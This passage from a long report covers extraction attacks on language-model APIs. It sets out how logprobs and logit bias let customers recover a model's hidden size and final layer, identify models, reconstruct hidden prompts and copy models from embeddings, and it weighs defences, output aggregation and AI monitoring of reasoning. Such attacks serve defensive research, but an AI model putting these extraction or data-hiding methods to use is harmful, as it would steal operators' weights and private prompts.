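|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| car | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| tree | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The customer sees only the logits. In every row, reply C equals reply A minus reply B, so he learns nothing new about W from it. Any further reply will also be a combination of A and B. Since he can find only two independent replies, he knows that the hidden size is two. He also knows that the logit for "car" is always the sum of those for "cat" and "dog", and that the logit for "tree" is always twice "cat" minus "dog", so he can calculate all four logits from any two of them.

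A customer can recover W only up to an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. If the company doubled every number in W and halved every hidden vector, for example, the logits would stay the same. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves that no number of answers can determine W exactly for a transformer, the standard design for language models.

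APIs usually return log-probabilities instead of logits, but these keep nearly all of the structure. The logprobs at one position differ from the logits by the same number for every token, and subtracting the average from each set removes that difference. Because of rounding errors, later replies are only approximately mixtures of earlier ones. Singular value decomposition measures how much each extra dimension contributes, and the contribution drops sharply after the h-th. Carlini and colleagues recovered the hidden size to within one on five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

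An operator could use the same redundancy to save bandwidth. Full logits for a 500-token reply take 200 MB, but the hidden vectors behind them take only 4 MB, with a hidden size of 4,096 and two bytes per number. The server could send the hidden vectors to a trusted machine outside the boundary, which would hold W and compute the customer's logits. This would put W at more risk, but a customer with full logits could recover most of W anyway.

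### What researchers recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities, tested five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct hidden size for all five.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
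| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. To keep the weights of the other three models secure, they only estimated what recovery would cost. The recovered values were off by less than 0.001 once they allowed for the unknown mixing of columns. They also found that ada and babbage used LayerNorm, one of two common ways of rescaling the hidden vector before the last step.

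None of these models gave customers full logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the top five tokens, but its logit bias setting let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. Neither feature reveals much in a single reply. But a large bias pushes a chosen token into the top five, so a customer could choose which logprobs to see and, over many requests, cover the whole vocabulary and obtain the full logits.

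Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*). In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of next-token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The drop in singular values came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data can only push the estimate up. Open models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they inferred a similar number of active parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo. The total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. OpenAI confirmed the other team's figure but asked them not to publish it, so the 4,096 guess comes only from this paper.

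The stolen matrix, W, was a small part of the model. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, W has about 410 million numbers, or 6 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model. In a terabyte model with a hidden size of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 200,000, it would be about 0.7 per cent. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer, and no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because the earlier parts of the model are not linear. Their result mattered because nobody had previously extracted precise parameters from a deployed transformer. Finlayson and colleagues went further and argued that providers did not need to change their APIs, since knowing the hidden size would not help a competitor build a better model.

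In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned the prompt along with the answer and so gave logprobs for every prompt token. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google introduced defences that blocked it or made it more expensive, though OpenAI did not remove logprobs altogether. The two teams don't describe the changes in detail. Finlayson and colleagues thought that OpenAI was relying on the attack being inefficient without logprobs.

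### Signatures, updates and hidden prompts

The set of logits that a model can produce also identifies it. Two models with different last layers produce different sets, and a full reply from one almost never fits the other. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many stages of training. A reply from one copy of the 70-million-parameter model did not fit the copies saved just before or after it, or copies of similar models.

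A customer who keeps querying a model can also track the company's updates to it. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but still fit the old pattern, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the pattern itself changes, the company has probably retrained the whole model. This can help competitors as well as honest customers who want to know what they are paying for.

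*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports a more detailed pattern, in which every set of logprobs lies on the surface of an ellipsoid specific to the model. This happens because modern language models rescale the hidden vector before the last step, which puts it on the surface of a sphere, and multiplying by W then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. In tests on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, comparing logprobs with these ellipsoids correctly identified the source model, even after the researchers had altered one model's logprobs to fit another's linear pattern. The check requires the parameters of the model's last layer but not the prompt.

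Finding the ellipsoid from outside is much harder than finding the hidden size. Carlini and colleagues describe a method that needs about h²/2 full sets of logits, where h is the hidden size. For a hidden size of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million sets, compared with a little over 4,096 to find the size. They carried out the method on a model with 14 million parameters and considered it prohibitive for large commercial models.

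Logits can also reveal information about the input. Finlayson and colleagues point out that researchers have used a model's output probabilities to reconstruct hidden prompts, such as the instructions a company adds before a customer's question. Their own result reduces the number of requests this takes. Once someone has worked out the pattern of a model with a hidden size of 4,096, about 4,096 probabilities determine all 100,000, so getting a full set takes around 800 requests instead of tens of thousands.

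*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the top 20 logits are enough to predict, with better than chance accuracy, many details of an input that the question did not ask about. Training the predictor took as few as 100 examples. Better than chance accuracy may still be low, but it matters for services that add private documents to a prompt and assume that a customer can learn only what the answer states.

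### Embeddings

An embedding model returns internal numbers that a chat model normally doesn't output. In vLLM, the length of an embedding is the model's hidden size, so one query reveals a value that took millions of queries to extract from a chat model. But a provider could shorten its embeddings by default, so their length is not always reliable evidence of the hidden size.

Embeddings are also well suited to copying a model. A customer can train his own model to produce the same vectors, and each text gives him 3,072 numbers to match. Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a copy learns far more per query from precise numbers than from labels, although they tested only small models. A million embeddings are 12 GB, or just over 1 per cent of the example service's daily output.

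A company is more exposed if it builds its embedding model by adding a private final layer to a public model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack that extracts the private layer from a language model built this way. The attacker can run the public part himself. If the private layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, he can work out the matrix from the embeddings of about 4,096 different texts. OpenAI's API would accept that many texts in two requests and return 50 MB.

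The vector also reveals something about the text it represents. At 17 bits per token, a 500-token text takes about 1 KB, so a 12 KB embedding has room for all of it, though this doesn't prove that the text can be recovered. But *What do your logits know?* found that a model's internal states revealed even more about the input than its top logits did, and an embedding is usually a version of those states. Companies should therefore protect embeddings of private documents as carefully as the documents themselves.

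### How much the defences against extraction achieve

Returning fewer numbers makes extraction harder but does not prevent it. Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries they needed per logit under different restrictions, and how precise the results were.

| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs and an adjustable bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| The top logprob only, and a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
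| No logprobs, and an adjustable bias | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing logprobs altogether multiplied the number of queries needed by about 15. The team also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, any method without logprobs would need at least about three queries per logit to reach the same precision. The limit at the time of five logprobs per token also increased the number of requests needed. With five, Finlayson and colleagues' stable method needs 25,000 requests to get one full set of probabilities from a vocabulary of 100,000. With today's 20, it would need about 5,300 if customers could still move tokens into the list of returned logprobs.

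For that reason, the most effective restriction is on the bias. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers to use it in the same request as logprobs, which makes their attack ten times more expensive. That would have raised the cost of finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to about $8,000. Removing the bias would be a stronger defense, since Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. A list of forbidden tokens could replace some of its legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the temperature, might leak logits through repeated queries.

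Rounding probabilities is a limited defense against copying a model. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not affect their attack on multi-class models. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. For most of the decision trees tested, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack, but for two trees the attack did not weaken until probabilities were rounded to two places.

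These results come from small models and may not hold for logprobs from a large one. Rounding logprobs to one decimal place, the remedy given earlier for hidden data, would add an error of up to 0.05 to each one. This should blur the sharp drop that reveals the hidden size, but a customer could partly compensate by collecting more replies.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision did not stop Carlini and colleagues from recovering its hidden size. They stored the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model at 8 bits and then 4 bits, and recovered the same hidden size with the same number of queries each time.

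In tests on GPT-2, ada and babbage, adding more noise to the logprobs made the recovered matrix less accurate, but it also makes logprobs less useful to customers. The noise has to be the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or the customer can average it away. Averaging 100 repetitions reduces independent noise to a tenth. OpenAI's API already varied from one request to the next, which Finlayson and colleagues modelled as a random choice among several slightly different sets of outputs. With four sets, their method still worked but needed about 133,000 requests for each full set of probabilities, up from 25,000.

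RAND recommends input reconstruction at Security Level 2. The company adds private text before each prompt and changes it from time to time, which gives an attacker less control over the output. This may hinder attacks that depend on exact prompts, but it cannot hide the last layer. A different prefix changes the hidden vector but not W, so the replies still fit the same pattern.

Changing the model would remove the pattern itself. Finlayson and colleagues mention designs that have no narrow last step, but a company would have to train a new model to use one. Carlini and colleagues propose an easier change, adding meaningless dimensions to the last layer after training. They made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768. This misleads customers about the model's size without affecting its answers much.

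### Copying behaviour from text

Distillation, which aims to match a model's performance, requires none of these equations. Carlini and colleagues distinguish it from extraction that tries to reproduce the model itself, and they leave open whether extraction is a greater danger than distillation from ordinary answers.

Logprobs can make distillation more efficient because they show which other tokens the model could have produced and how likely each one was. If a token has a probability of 10 per cent, a customer with only text would have to sample the same position about 900 times to estimate that figure to within one percentage point, while a customer with logprobs can read it from one response. The advantage in distillation is smaller than this, because a model in training does not need the exact probability at every position and can learn from many different prompts. The 100-fold saving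 that Tramèr and colleagues measured is also not a good estimate for distilling a language model, because it came from reproducing small classifiers almost exactly.

Output size matters more here than in extraction. The table compares the size of a training set of one million 500-token answers with the example service's text output of 1 TB a day.

| What the customer collects | Payload | Share of one day's text output |
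|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 GB | 0.2% |
| Text with top-20 logprobs | 72 GB | 7% |
| Text with full logits | 200 TB | 200 days' output |

A cap sized for text would prevent distillation from full logits on this scale, and would probably also reveal a customer who collected top-20 logprobs quickly from one account. It could not stop a customer who collected text. At Claude Opus 5's batch price, the million answers would cost $6,250, plus the cost of the prompts. Whether a million answers are enough depends on what the customer wants to copy. Copying a narrow skill, such as one style of customer-service reply, should take far fewer answers than copying general ability.

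Limits on the number of queries have a similar problem. RAND estimates that even a limit of 100 tokens a second for each credential would probably make stealing all the weights take months. A customer who wants only the last layer needs much less output. Carlini and colleagues used fewer than 40 million queries to find the hidden size of a gpt-3.5-turbo model. At one output token per query, an account limited to 100 tokens a second could send them all in less than five days. The million answers for distillation contain 500 million tokens, which would take one such account 58 days, or 20 accounts three days.

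The operator therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. RAND recommends combining signs of unusual behaviour across each user's sessions and across all users at any one time, to detect attacks spread over many fictitious customers. If a distillation attempt is severe, it recommends suspending the account as well as blocking the queries. RAND considers these AI-specific measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of this kind, and that tracking queries across all customers raises privacy problems.

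Hiding a model's reasoning removes more of the useful material. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, a customer who sees only the answer gets less than 5 per cent of what the model wrote. The customer can't train another model on the intermediate steps, but can still train it to reach the same answers. Hiding the reasoning does not protect the last layer if the API returns logprobs for the answer, because the model uses the same matrix W to produce every token.

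A company cannot withhold the answers its customers pay for. Tramèr and colleagues showed on small models that labels alone are enough to make a close copy, given enough queries. A language model's output text serves as its labels, so a text-only API provides one label per token.

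## What do customers and researchers lose when features are withheld?

The companies with the strongest closed models have already stopped returning logprobs from many of them. For some uses, customers can cheaply substitute logprobs from any competent model. Other uses require logprobs from one particular model, which customers can't get elsewhere.

### Who still returns logprobs

OpenAI still has a logprobs setting. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its older chat interface, allows up to 20 logprobs per token but warns that support varies by model. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most intelligent model, and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot turn reasoning off, so they should return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can turn it off. Terra reasons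 by default, so a customer who wants its logprobs has to give up the reasoning.

Logprobs have been unreliable even with reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users who turned reasoning off got five logprobs per token from GPT-5.1 but only one from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Requesting two or more from those three models caused a server error. A later test got 20 from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These look like faults rather than policy, because the API has a separate message for a deliberate refusal ("logprobs are not supported with reasoning models"). Classification software often needs logprobs together with Structured Outputs, which forces an answer into a fixed format, but in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got an empty list of logprobs whenever he used both.

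Google introduced logprobs on Vertex AI in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them on Google's developer blog as a way to build more reliable applications. Google has since withdrawn them from its newer models. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug or deliberate. The reply was that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them when J_Kvt tested it.

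Customers had little warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user running a classifier reported that requests that had worked the day before were failing. The API rejected the whole request, so the classifier lost its answers as well as the log-probabilities. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year in which access came and went and moved between Google's two APIs. At one stage Google also limited daily use of the feature, according to an error message quoted in *Get logprobs at output token level*. A user received it after three calls, and it said he had reached the day's maximum.

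Anthropic does not offer log-probabilities to developers who reach its models through software written for OpenAI's API. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias as "ignored", so a program that requests them gets an ordinary answer and no error. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own API for some other missing features, but not for logprobs.

The evidence for xAI is thinner. The documentation of Pydantic, a third-party library, lists a setting for 0 to 20 logprobs on xAI's models but doesn't specify which Grok models support it. Hosts of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have offered more access to logprobs. Anyscale's *Output log probabilities* shows the feature working with Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and LangChain includes a top-K setting for Fireworks, another host.

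| Provider | Models with logprobs | Models without |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, up to 20 with reasoning off | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, and any model while it reasons |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, by one user's test | Gemini 3 series |
| Anthropic | none through its OpenAI-compatible interface | all Claude models through that interface |
| xAI | up to 20, models unclear | unclear |
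| Hosts of open models | Mixtral on Anyscale; top-K on Fireworks | varies by host |
| Self-hosted open models | any, up to the whole vocabulary | none |

None of these documents gives a reason. Protection against extraction and distillation is an obvious possible reason, since OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after researchers recovered parts of their models. But Google launched logprobs on Vertex AI more than a year after those findings, which its own researchers had helped produce, so it did not then consider the risk enough to withhold the feature. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another OpenAI forum thread, a user points out that the company's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first, o1-preview, and calls this "a symptom or choice".

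### Confidence scores and thresholds

The most common use of logprobs is to decide when to trust an answer. Suppose a bank asks a model to label each payment "fraud" or "fine". If the logprob of "fine" is –0.105, the model gives that label a probability of about 90 per cent, because e^–0.105 ≈ 0.9. The bank can send every payment whose label has a probability below, say, 95 per cent to a person for review. It can also change the threshold later without running the model again.

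The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* wanted logprobs for this purpose. The developer who started *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had used them to score answers drawn from retrieved documents, but could no longer do so after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

Without logprobs, the bank can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability is p and it takes n samples, the standard error of its estimate is

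√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.9 and 20 samples, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, too large for a threshold of 95 per cent. OpenAI's chat interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, which reduces the error to 2.7 points.

Sampling works worst when the model is highly confident, which is where many thresholds lie. Even if all 128 answers agree, the bank can only be 95 per cent confident that the model gives other answers less than about 2.3 per cent of the time. With logprobs, the bank could tell a probability of 99 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent in a single reply, instead of sampling about 300 replies for each payment.

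The extra cost depends on how the company bills repeated answers. Take a 500-token prompt with a one-token answer, and assume an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

| Method | Tokens billed | Relative cost | Answer payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with two logprobs | 500 in, 1 out | 1 | 18 bytes |
| 128 answers from one request | 500 in, 128 out | 2.3 | 512 bytes |
| 128 separate requests | 64,000 in, 128 out | 128 | 512 bytes |

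OpenAI charges for the generated tokens of every answer, as in the second row. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface accepts only one answer per request, so the third row applies to its customers, although Anthropic's native API can reduce that cost by storing a repeated prompt.

As the last column shows, withdrawing logprobs to reduce output can increase it. For short labels, repeated sampling sends 28 times as many bytes as the logprobs it replaces. It also gives a thief inside the server more words in which to hide stolen data. At the 0.08 bits per token estimated earlier for checked text, 128 answers could hide about ten bits. For long answers, repeated sampling can send less. Ten copies of a 500-token reply take 20 KB, while one copy with top-20 logprobs takes 72 KB. But if the customer needs only the logprob of each chosen token, one copy takes 5.5 KB.

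A probability read from logprobs can be inaccurate. Answers given a probability of 90 per cent may be right only 70 per cent of the time. The customer has to compare scores with known answers, adjust the threshold, and repeat this whenever the model changes. Sampling needs the same adjustment, because it estimates the same quantity with more noise.

### Ranking

A search service can ask a model whether each document is relevant to a query and sort the documents by the probability of "yes". Sorting 100 documents this way takes 100 requests. If the API returns only text, 40 of the documents might get a "yes" and tie for first place.

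The service could ask for a score out of ten instead, which leaves fewer ties, or compare documents in pairs. Comparing every pair among 100 documents would take 4,950 comparisons. An efficient sorting method would need at least 525, and more if the model contradicted itself. The cheapest substitute is to put all the documents in one prompt and ask for an ordered list. That needs only a few hundred output tokens, but the list doesn't show how far apart the documents are, or whether even the first is any good.

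### Unreliable answers

Logprobs are a weaker guide to whether a longer answer is true, because they measure the probability of its exact wording. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France might start half its answers with "Paris" and the other half with "The capital". Each opening has a probability of only 50 per cent, although all the answers give the same fact. Repeated sampling avoids this problem if the customer groups the answers by meaning, and a group that contains nearly every answer is a sign of confidence. However, ten samples use ten times as many output tokens as one, and the customer needs a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. For this use, a customer may be better off with sampling even when logprobs are available.

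Reasoning models widen the gap. If r is the reasoning that a model writes first and a is its answer, the overall probability of the answer is

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) × P(a | r)

which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. A logprob on the final answer gives only P(a | r), for the one r that the model happened to write. Suppose seven runs in ten reason their way to answer A and three to answer B, and each run is nearly certain by the time it finishes. The logprob would show almost 100 per cent either way, while the true figure for A is 70 per cent.

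So a customer who loses logprobs on a reasoning model's answers loses less than it seems, because he would have had to sample the whole process repeatedly anyway. That sampling is expensive. If each run takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and 500 of answer, ten runs use 105,000 tokens and cost about $1.30 at Claude Opus 5's batch price. OpenAI's instruction to drop logprobs while a model reasons would make technical sense because sampling is needed anyway, though the company does not give this as its reason.

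### Evaluation

Researchers who test models use log-probabilities to detect changes that right-or-wrong scores don't show. For example, a model might give the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 60 per cent, and its successor might give it 65 per cent. Both models pick the same option, so they get the same score, but the log-probabilities show the improvement.

Rare behaviour is harder still to measure from text. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a harmful reply to some prompt, a tester would need about 3 million replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. A logprob could in principle reveal the risk in one reply, but limiting the list to the top 20 tokens hides many such cases, because a token that unlikely will often fall outside it. OpenAI gives any chosen token outside the top 20 a placeholder value of –9999.

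Before the recent withdrawals, researchers had already lost a way to measure how probable a passage written by someone else is under a model. This requires logprobs for the prompt, which OpenAI stopped returning in 2023. Repeated sampling can't replace them, because the chance that a model would write a given 500-token passage word for word is far too small to estimate by counting.

### Checking what the provider is running

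A customer who pays for a named model has to trust that the provider is running it. A provider might store the weights at lower precision to save money, or retrain the model without announcing it. The logprob tracking by Chauvin and colleagues, described earlier, lets customers detect such changes.

Small changes in a model are much harder to detect from text alone. If an update raises the probability of some token from 50 to 52 per cent, a customer counting how often the token appears would need about 9,800 replies before the update and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, at the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms. The token's logprob would rise by 0.039, so a few replies would be enough if logprobs for identical requests differ by about 0.001, as assumed earlier. If the probability moved by only a tenth of a percentage point, counting would require nearly 4 million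 replies before the update and as many after it, while the logprob would still move by 0.002.

Customers are losing the other signals too. OpenAI's API used to return a system fingerprint, a code identifying the configuration that served the request, which helped customers notice changes. OpenAI now marks both the fingerprint and the seed setting as deprecated, meaning it advises against using them and may remove them. The same reference lists a dated version of GPT-5.5, which customers can keep using when the undated name switches to a newer version, but no dated version of any GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 model. GPT-4.1, the model that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

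When a provider withdraws logprobs, the operator's own checker has fewer uncertain digits to allow for, so a thief inside the server has less room to hide data in the output. But customers can no longer easily tell whether the provider has replaced the model. Their monitoring works against a provider that quietly changes its model but reports accurate logprobs. It would do little against an intruder who controls the server, since he could send false logprobs along with the altered text.

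*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries and read answers. It mainly calls for access to a model's internals, which no public API offers, so top-20 logprobs would meet only a small part of that need. An auditor can sign a contract and work on the company's premises, where the output never crosses the capped boundary, but a journalist or university group testing a model without asking permission has only the public API.

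### Embeddings, images, speech and video

Embeddings are the hardest of these outputs to withdraw because customers store them and keep depending on them. A search service converts each document into a vector once, stores the vectors, and converts every new query with the same model, because vectors from different models are not comparable. If the provider withdraws the model, the service cannot process new queries until it has converted every document again with another model. For 10 million documents of 500 tokens each, that means reading 5 billion tokens and storing 123 GB of new vectors.

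When image output is withheld, how much a customer loses depends on the picture. A model can write a short program that draws a chart or diagram on the customer's own machine, so a few kilobytes of text replace a megabyte of pixels. No short program can replace a realistic photograph of a product that has not been built yet. When speech output is withheld, the customer's phone can read a text reply aloud. That is enough for a weather report, but not for a service built on a particular voice, such as the custom voices OpenAI lets companies create from recordings. Generated video has no text substitute.

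Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes how much of its revenue comes from each kind of output, but price lists allow a rough comparison of revenue with bytes sent. The service in the earlier examples sends 5 million images a day, which make up 1 per cent of its replies and 88 per cent of its bytes. At the prices for a square GPT Image 2 picture, the images would bring in between $30,000 and $1.1 million a day. The text would bring in $3.1 million a day if customers paid Claude Opus 5's batch price for all of it. Images would then account for between 1 and 25 per cent of the revenue.

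| Output | Price used | Revenue per GB sent |
|---|---|---|
| Text | $12.50 per million tokens | $3,125 |
| Image, high quality, 1.5 MB | $0.211 each | $141 |
| Image, low quality, 1.5 MB | $0.006 each | $4 |

These figures combine two companies' prices and leave out the cost of computing. They are also calculated as if every user paid per item, but many people use chatbots for free or by subscription. If a subscriber leaves because the service can no longer make pictures, the company also loses the revenue from his text use, so images may be worth more than their price. OpenAI bills by the token, and its reference mentions no separate charge for logprobs, so a company that withdraws them loses money only if customers leave.

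### The open-weight alternative

Customers who need logprobs can run a model on their own machines with vLLM, which returns the logprob of every token in the vocabulary. Nobody can then withdraw the feature overnight. The work that suffers most from the loss of logprobs, such as labelling payments or sorting documents, is also easy to move because it rarely needs the most capable model. At the reading speed assumed earlier, 10,000 tokens a second, one accelerator could label 1.7 million payments a day from 500-token prompts.

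However, an open model's logprobs can't replace a closed model's, because they give only the probabilities that the open model assigns. Someone can use them as a second check on text GPT-6 Astra wrote, but they don't show what probability Astra gave that text, whether OpenAI has changed Astra since last week, or how close Astra came to producing a harmful reply.

Withholding these features therefore mainly hurts evaluators, auditors and customers who monitor their providers, because they need numbers from the model itself. They are also a small market. A company that withdraws logprobs will probably lose some cheap classification work to open models and hear complaints on its forum, but it has little financial reason to bring the feature back.

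## What lies between offering every feature and offering text alone?

An operator has options between returning every number and returning none. A bank that labels payments only needs to know which ones to send for review, and a search service only needs its documents in order. The operator can do part of the customer's work before the data leaves its servers, round the numbers, or send a compact code that an outside machine turns into a picture or a voice. It can ration any output that is still too large.

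### Computing the result inside

The server that labels a payment "fraud" or "fine" already has the probability of each word. The bank could send its 95 per cent threshold with the payment and get back the label and a yes or no for whether the probability met the threshold. That reply can take only four forms, so a thief who controls the server can hide at most two bits in it, even if nobody checks the answer. The drawback is that the bank would have to run the payments again to apply a different threshold later.

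A customer who wants to sort 100 documents by relevance now collects 100 probabilities. The server could instead sort the documents and return only their order, in 100 bytes. Because there are 100! possible orders and log₂ 100! is about 525 bits, even an entirely false list could carry only about 66 bytes of stolen data. The customer could not tell whether the top document was relevant unless the server added a rough score for each one, which would take another 100 bytes.

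The operator can also take over the repeated sampling that customers use in place of logprobs. The model answers the question 128 times, software on the server groups the answers, and the customer receives the most common one with its count. The count takes one byte, while 128 answers of 500 tokens would take 256 KB. This would suit reasoning models, whose logprobs are a poor measure of confidence in the answer. It saves no computing, though, and the customer has to accept the operator's rule for which answers mean the same thing.

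Scoring a passage, or measuring how probable it is under a model, is harder to offer safely. Researchers need only the sum of the passage's logprobs, a single four-byte number, whereas top-20 logprobs for a 10,000-token document take 1.4 MB. But if two passages differ only in their last token, their sums differ by exactly the gap between two logits, so a customer could recover logits one query at a time. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, about 17 million short queries would reveal that size. An operator offering sums would have to round them or limit how many near-identical passages each customer can score.

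Embeddings offer the largest saving in server output, because most customers want them only for search. Google presents its File Search tool as a managed alternative to building a retrieval system from embeddings. With such a tool, a customer with 10 million documents would not have to download 123 GB of vectors. Each search could return ten document identifiers, about 80 bytes, whereas the query's vector alone takes 12 KB. But the customer has to leave the documents with the company and can't use the vectors for anything else, such as grouping similar documents or spotting duplicates.

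Thiergart and colleagues propose the same approach for a laboratory's internal network. In their draft standard, they suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, so that the data never reaches the capped boundary. They suggest aggregating any outputs that must leave and extracting only what is necessary. For example, if an evaluation produces ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each, the answers take up 20 MB, a right-or-wrong mark for each takes 1,250 bytes in total, and the average score takes four bytes. But someone who receives only the average can't examine the mistakes or regrade the answers, and an outside auditor would have to trust the grading software of the company under audit.

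Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the protected model send out only a high-level experiment plan, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out. A public service could try something similar with long documents. A weaker model outside could expand a 1,000-token outline (4 KB) into a 20,000-token report that would otherwise take 80 KB. Thiergart and colleagues don't report testing how much this would reduce quality.

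Removing the model's reasoning, which they also recommend, cuts a reply with 10,000 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer from 42 KB to 2 KB. Because the model may need that reasoning later in the conversation, Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research proposes storing it in the data centre under an identifier. A 16-byte identifier would then replace the 53 KB encrypted field, which is the hardest part of the reply to check. Customers who forbid the company to store their data could not use this version. Greenblatt also wants the company to keep the discarded drafts and have another AI monitor everything the model writes, since nobody outside will see most of it.

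Each of these functions needs software close to the weights, and Thiergart and colleagues want as little software there as possible. Their enclaves run only code that the operator has tested and signed, so customers could choose from a fixed set of functions but could not run their own. A sorting routine or a counter is a small addition, but a search index with millions of customers' documents is a large one, and a flaw in it might let an intruder in.

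### Sending fewer digits

An embedding of 3,072 four-byte numbers takes 12,288 bytes. Storing only whether each number is positive, at one bit per number, reduces this to 384 bytes. Storing only the first 256 numbers, at one byte each, reduces it to 256 bytes.

Cutting a vector short works because some companies train their models for it. In Matryoshka representation learning, training scores the first 256 numbers, the first 512 and so on, each as a complete embedding, which pushes the most useful information to the front. Google trains its embedding models this way and lets customers choose the length. On MTEB, a standard collection of tests for embeddings, its text-only model scores 68.16 with 2,048 numbers, 67.99 with 768, 66.19 with 256 and 63.31 with 128.

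OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* states that text-embedding-3-large cut to 256 numbers still beats the older text-embedding-ada-002 at its full 1,536. OpenAI gives the full-length text-embedding-3-large a score of 64.6 per cent, and a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *MTEB benchmark for v3 small embedding model with 256 dimensions* cites a table that puts the 256-number version at 62.0.

These averages make short vectors look better for search than they are, because MTEB mixes search with easier tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, tested shortening and rounding together on 38 tasks and found that search scores fell far more than any others. When they cut one model's vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64, it kept 97 per cent of its score for judging pairs of sentences and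 67 per cent for search. Their search results come from three small collections, because they dropped every task that took longer than 15 minutes. They expect larger losses on larger collections, where more documents could be mistaken for the nearest match.

Rounding each number in a vector to one byte lowers test scores only slightly. The software finds the smallest and largest value at each position and divides the range into 256 equal steps. In Ponel and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average score by at most 1.5 percentage points. *HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026) compared 33 models on 551 search tasks and scored their ranked results, with the best model reaching about 65 out of 100. Rounding to one byte lowered scores by an average of 1.95 points, and rounding to one bit lowered them by 6.5.

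The evidence on one-bit vectors conflicts for Mixedbread's model mxbai-embed-large-v1. Ponel and colleagues found that it kept only 49 per cent of its search score, while Hugging Face's *Binary and Scalar Embedding Quantization for Significantly Faster & Cheaper Retrieval* (2024), written with Mixedbread staff, reported 92.5 per cent. Most of the gap is probably due to how the vectors were compared. One-bit vectors are meant to be compared by counting the positions where they differ. Ponel and colleagues' software instead packed eight bits into each byte and treated the bytes as ordinary numbers, so a change in one bit could count for 128 times as much as a change in another. Hugging Face's figure is the better guide to what a customer would get.

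| Form of an mxbai-embed-large-v1 vector | Bytes | Search score kept |
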